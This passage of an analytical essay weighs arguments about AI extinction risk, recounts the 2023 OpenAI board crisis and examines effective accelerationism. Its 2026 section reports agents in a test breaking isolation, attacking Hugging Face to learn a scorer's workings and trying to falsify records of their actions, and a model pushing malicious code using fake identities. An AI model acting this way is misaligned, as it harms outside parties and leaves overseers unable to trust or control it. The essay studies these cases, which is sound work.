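A better version of the comparison looks at believers' methods rather than their motives. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the case for doom closer to theology than science. By their standard, flat-Earth belief is wrong but not theological, because it starts from things people can see. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, for reasoning about idealised, ultra-powerful beings that do not exist, relying on parables, and making no clear predictions about existing systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and their argument should be checked just as García Martínez's should.

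The strongest part of Barnett and colleagues' argument is about friendly chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a model's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because training rewarded friendliness and many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should think so without a specific sign of malice. This is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as sinister. It is weaker as reassurance, because people know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone, but they have only a few years' experience with capable AI.

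Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but also left them with a love of ice cream. But evolution can adjust only the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. They also reject the claim that developers get only one try. Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and fix faults.

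Commenters on the essay raised two fair objections. One was that a system need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be frightening enough. The other was that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, so both sides should expect not to see them today. But if the behaviour of today's systems is equally likely on either view, it neither supports nor refutes the fear of doom.

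Under probability theory, if catching a model in a plot would raise the estimate of danger, then watching for plots and finding none must lower it, at least slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail and cheating by AI models in support of their theory, so they have to give some weight to good behaviour. Likewise, Barnett and colleagues, who count the rarity of such plots against the theory, have to give some weight to bad behaviour, and there was more of it to consider in 2026.

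### Misbehaving models in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A flaw in the test had made many of those tasks impossible, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, with some small successes. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the details are less certain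 than the broad account.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of incident in August. During one of its tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute knew of no real-world harm, but it described the deception as unusually severe and called the matter "a serious security incident", according to the legal news service Out-Law. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

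Such incidents still appear to be rare. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that a scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026, among transcripts the scan had missed.

Rare or not, these observations are the kind that Barnett and colleagues asked for, and they support two steps of the extinction argument. The first is that it is hard to set an AI system's goals. Training had produced systems that pursued a passing score by means their developers had not chosen. The second is that most goals give a system reasons to seek things like deception and outside resources, which were useful here for getting that score. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the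 Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot". A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found concealment useful. People who worry about AI have given that same explanation for years, as in the example of the coffee robot.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. There is no sign that any agent aimed to kill people or to take control of anything beyond the test and the systems around it. People discovered what had happened, and in the British case a single maintainer stopped it. Barnett and colleagues could add that humans often cheat in exams too.

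The causes are also unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outside researchers to find out: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developers' fixes address the cause. If developers can find the cause and remove it, that will support the view that AI can become safe through ordinary trial and error. If their fixes mostly teach models to hide the behaviour, trial and error will stop working just as the systems become more dangerous.

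## The OpenAI board crisis and effective accelerationism

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no explanation. Most of the evidence published since suggests that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. At the time, however, many people in Silicon Valley thought that effective altruists on the board had tried to wreck the leading AI company because they feared what it was building. If so, AI doomerism and effective altruism, the two movements García Martínez criticizes, had together nearly destroyed OpenAI.

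### From the firing to Altman's return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group and kept the non-profit's board in charge when it later took investors' money. The directors' duty was to see that AGI benefited humanity, even at the investors' expense. The board had six members that November. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The three outside directors were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question site Quora; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

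Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Toner had been at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill. Shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman had told a reporter, "None of our board members are effective altruists." The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* rebutted this by citing McCauley's position. It also claimed that the other directors behind the firing had links to the movement, but the evidence for Sutskever and D'Angelo is much weaker.

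At noon on the Friday, Altman joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired, according to a post by Brockman that Fortune (2023) reported. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. In its announcement, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* pointed out that OpenAI did not say what he had been less than candid about.

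The directors almost immediately lost control. By Saturday morning Altman's allies were at his house designing a backup company called "Phoenix", according to Farnam Street's outline of an interview with Brockman. On Sunday evening the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, a minority investor, then created a research division for Altman and Brockman to run. By Monday afternoon more than 95 per cent of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, Platformer reported, and Sutskever had apologised and asked for Altman back. TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023) reported that OpenAI soon agreed in principle to Altman's return and a partly new board. D'Angelo stayed on, while Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

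### García Martínez's response that weekend

García Martínez discussed the crisis with Dan Romero and Erik Torenberg in Moment of Zen's *The Sam Altman Episode* (2023). They recorded it at noon Pacific time on Sunday 19 November, before Shear's appointment, Microsoft's announcement, the employees' letter and Sutskever's apology. Anything García Martínez said about the board's motives was a guess made without most of the important facts.

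The guess is not on record. The episode has no known transcript, its notes attribute no opinion to any of the three men, and García Martínez has no known posts about the crisis from that week. He may have blamed effective altruists, the board's incompetence or something else.

The chapter list roughly shows what interested the speakers. "The Battle of EA vs e/acc" lasts eight seconds. They spent nearly four minutes on the legal complexities of OpenAI's structure, about three on Elon Musk and Microsoft, and two and a half on the betting odds for Altman's future. The longest chapter, at 17 minutes, is about the future of AI and OpenAI, so an argument about effective altruism could have continued there. But nothing in the list suggests that the episode was mainly an attack on doomers.

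### Was it a doomer coup?

Mike Solana made a vivid version of the charge in *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, an essay for his publication Pirate Wires. He wrote that "a handful of decel cult members hacked the non-profit entity" to save the world from a demon promised by their atheist faith. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the accelerationists' insult for people who want to slow AI development. Solana had been a guest on Moment of Zen several times, but there is no evidence that García Martínez agreed with this description. Solana also had doubts about his own side, and ended by asking why so many people who love start-ups had cheered for Microsoft and whether they might be a cult too.

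Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, made a similar accusation in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Information. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. Khosla had money at stake and, like Solana, wrote before much was known about the board's reasons.

Some evidence supported their theory. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025) recounts that the investor Peter Thiel had repeatedly warned Altman that effective altruists worried about AI safety had "taken over" the company. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought The Atlantic's reporting strongly supported the view that the dispute was over commercial speed and caution. Solana's strongest evidence was a New York Times report that Toner had told an OpenAI executive that destroying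 the company would fulfil her mission as a director. That remark shows how much she was willing to sacrifice. But she made it after the firing, when the company was already at risk of falling apart, and it does not explain why she voted to remove Altman.

The suspicion of a hidden agenda also had some basis. Techdirt has collected forum posts in which prominent effective altruists recommended recruiting people by talking about global poverty and keeping quiet about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. These statements are good evidence of calculated marketing, but they don't show a plan to seize a company.

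The biggest problem for the theory is that only two of the six directors, Toner and McCauley, had clear ties to effective altruism. A majority required four votes, so they needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo, and a motive that belonged to Toner and McCauley alone cannot explain the result. Fear of extinction did not neatly divide the two sides either. In a passage quoted in Offline's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, Altman had written that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal.

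Sutskever did worry about the pace of development, but he also complained about Altman's honesty. According to TBPN Digest, he told Toner that Altman set senior employees against each other, and he sent her self-destructing documents recording what he considered Altman's lies. In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Much of his material came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved, so the memo is better evidence of his motives than of Altman's conduct.

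According to TBPN Digest, when Murati raised her own complaints with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she made clear that she did not plan to share her feedback with the board. If this account is accurate, a senior executive with no known tie to effective altruism had found it hard to criticise Altman safely. It also makes the board's confidence seem less foolish, because the directors had reason to think that senior staff shared their concerns, though they badly misjudged what those staff would do once Altman was gone.

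Altman's supporters could point out in his defense that two people well placed to know ruled out safety as the cause, though this also weakens the theory that doomers removed him. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices", and called it a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote that the board's reasoning was "completely different" from a specific disagreement on safety. Both men were trying to calm the company, but Shear was worried about AI himself, so he would have had little reason to hide a safety motive out of hostility to such concerns.

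Toner said at the time that the issue was "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. In 2024 she and McCauley described the firing as an attempt to salvage OpenAI's self-regulation, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter*. One grievance was that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. Although Toner and McCauley had an obvious interest in justifying themselves, their explanation matches the board's original statement, Sutskever's memo and the later findings of the New Yorker reporter Andrew Marantz. He told Offline that the firing "wasn't one thing" but an accumulation of small details that made people feel Altman was telling contradictory stories.

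Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account of a similar incident from before 2020, in which Altman told Dario and Daniela Amodei that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman remembers accusing the Amodeis only of "political behavior". The Amodeis left to found Anthropic, a rival, so their version needs some caution, but the incident happened years before the board crisis and the account does not rely on Toner or McCauley.

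The struggle over board seats helps explain the timing of Altman's firing. Three of the nine directors had left earlier in 2023, and those who remained could not agree on replacements. In October Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman began trying to have her removed. The New Yorker reported that some directors compared notes and concluded that he had falsely told them that fellow directors supported her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view admitted that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone. If Altman had succeeded in removing Toner, he would probably have been able to choose new directors, and the board might never again have had the votes to remove him.

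In the forum thread *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, a commenter cited press reports that someone had told Sutskever, shortly before the firing, of a goal to remove effective altruists from the board. One reason was to keep the press from portraying OpenAI as "a bunch of effective altruists". The movement's bad reputation after FTX may therefore have helped cause the crisis by giving Altman's side a reason to push Toner out. The original poster first used a title saying that effective altruists were out, but dropped it after learning that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, liked the movement.

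Distrust of Altman is the best single explanation for his firing, but worry about AI probably made that distrust more urgent. Directors who think a product could be dangerous rely heavily on what its chief executive tells them. Mowshowitz discusses confirmation of a report that someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without a safety board's approval. Such an omission raises concerns about both candour and safety. Calling the firing a doomer coup treats safety as the only concern and ignores the executives who were concerned only about candour.

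The charge of incompetence is better supported. The board gave no examples, failed to prepare the staff or Microsoft, and went through two interim chief executives in a weekend. Platformer, which was sympathetic to the board's worries, concluded that the board had "overplayed its hand". None of this affects the argument for extinction risk, since people can be right about a danger and still run a company badly.

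### What effective accelerationism claims

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a response to the people Solana was attacking. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who led quantum machine-learning work at Google X and posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos". In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale calls e/acc a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements".

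According to Salon (2024), accelerationists expect AGI to lead by default to cures for disease, a solution to climate change, and perhaps immortality and the settlement of space. They also want civilisation to grow as much as possible. According to a machine-generated summary of a December 2023 interview, Nouns News' *Who Is Beff Jezos*, Verdon wants to reach a "type one civilization", which commands roughly all the energy available on its planet. Verdon supports this goal by arguing from physics that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing and using energy. Even if that is true, it does not follow that people ought to help, since cancer also grows by capturing energy.

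The political argument is easier to defend. Verdon fears a future in which governments grant a few companies a monopoly on AI and those companies decide what the models may output. He wants open-source models, which anyone can download and change, as a hedge against this. Safety rules could well protect large incumbents, because their larger legal staffs make it easier for them to comply than for start-ups. Open models protect against people misusing power, but if the danger is that nobody can control a capable system, giving everyone a copy does not remove it.

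Verdon and his co-founder, known as Bayeslord, made their case for more than two hours in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), released on 11 March. One chapter is titled "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside", meaning that delay also kills people whom better technology would have saved.

The lives lost to delay count against slowing AI, but a small cut in the risk of extinction could outweigh them. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year earlier would save a tenth of them, or 6 million. A year's delay would then be worth it only if it reduced the risk of extinction enough to save more than 6 million lives on average. With 8 billion people alive, the break-even reduction is 6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would save all 60 million, the break-even reduction is 0.75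 points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could accept that a year's delay would lose all 60 million lives and still favour it if it lowered the risk to 9 per cent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

An accelerationist has to argue that the risk is tiny or that a delay would not reduce it. The second claim is more promising, because a pause in one country might hand the lead to a less careful one, and developers may need to build systems to find their faults. Moment of Zen's notes also include a chapter on the argument that the movement is "anti-fragile", meaning that it gains from shocks, one for the other side on whether humans are now in the position of the Neanderthals, and one on whether people will botch AI as they "botched nuclear". Fear of accidents did hold back nuclear power, which led to more pollution from other fuels. But societies can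 recover from a reactor accident and learn from it, and the two sides dispute whether they could recover from losing control of AI.

The main political objection to the movement is that it treats technology's course as something people must obey. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, argues in Techdirt that its choice of "accelerate or die" leaves no room for democratic decisions, and that labels like "decel" make a question sound like disloyalty. Brock goes too far in calling the outlook fascist, since the founders praise decentralisation, free speech and a variety of subcultures. Those commitments are also their best reply to the objection, but they do not justify the slogan, which Verdon repeats in the podcast *The Last Invention*. If acceleration is inevitable, there is no need to fight decels, and if decels can stop it, societies have a choice and accelerationists must show that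 acceleration is the better option.

"Decel" also lumps together people who want different things. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop. Toner and McCauley asked governments to build effective regulation, which is compatible with continued development. In November 2023 they were trying to supervise a chief executive, and someone who opposes a pause can still think a board needs truthful information from its chief executive.

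### How far García Martínez agrees

García Martínez was not a listed speaker in the March episode. A catalogue that includes podcasts by Labenz, an AI podcaster who took part in the debate, credits García Martínez with every Moment of Zen episode it lists, including this one. The credit seems to reflect his role as a host.

García Martínez joined a conversation with Verdon and Bayeslord in December 2023, just after Forbes had revealed Verdon's identity. The notes to Moment of Zen's *Who Is Beff Jezos* list a chapter called "Antonio joins" at 7:25 and a six-minute chapter called "Decels and the rebellion" at 56:25, but they do not identify the speakers in the second. Labenz, who has tested frontier models for dangerous behaviour, was there too, so taking part did not make someone an accelerationist.

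Crypto is the most likely common ground. More than ten minutes of the conversation were about combining crypto with AI and decentralising the AI supply chain, and Torenberg's other podcast, Upstream, re-released the conversation as *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). García Martínez was building a crypto company at the time. He also shared the founders' dislike of effective altruism and of Yudkowsky, but he is not known to have endorsed the movement or called himself a member.

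His older views fit effective accelerationism poorly. He had dismissed utilitarianism as "ethics by Excel spreadsheet", but the argument from opportunity cost makes the same kind of calculation, weighing lives saved by AI against lives at risk. He also disliked the lack of fixed limits in maximising well-being, and maximising civilisation's growth has the same problem. His scepticism about transhumanism and his attachment to family, religion and home town are hard to reconcile with a programme of immortality and cosmic expansion. Even his optimism is uncertain, since he predicted mass unemployment and possible revolt in 2017. Nothing on record shows that he shares the accelerationists' philosophy, though he and they have the same opponents.

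Even less of what he thought after 2023 is on record. No public statement by him on AI risk from 2025 or 2026 has turned up in news coverage, though he may have discussed it on X or in recordings without transcripts. So it is unknown whether the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, or the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism that autumn, changed his mind about AI doomerism or effective altruism.
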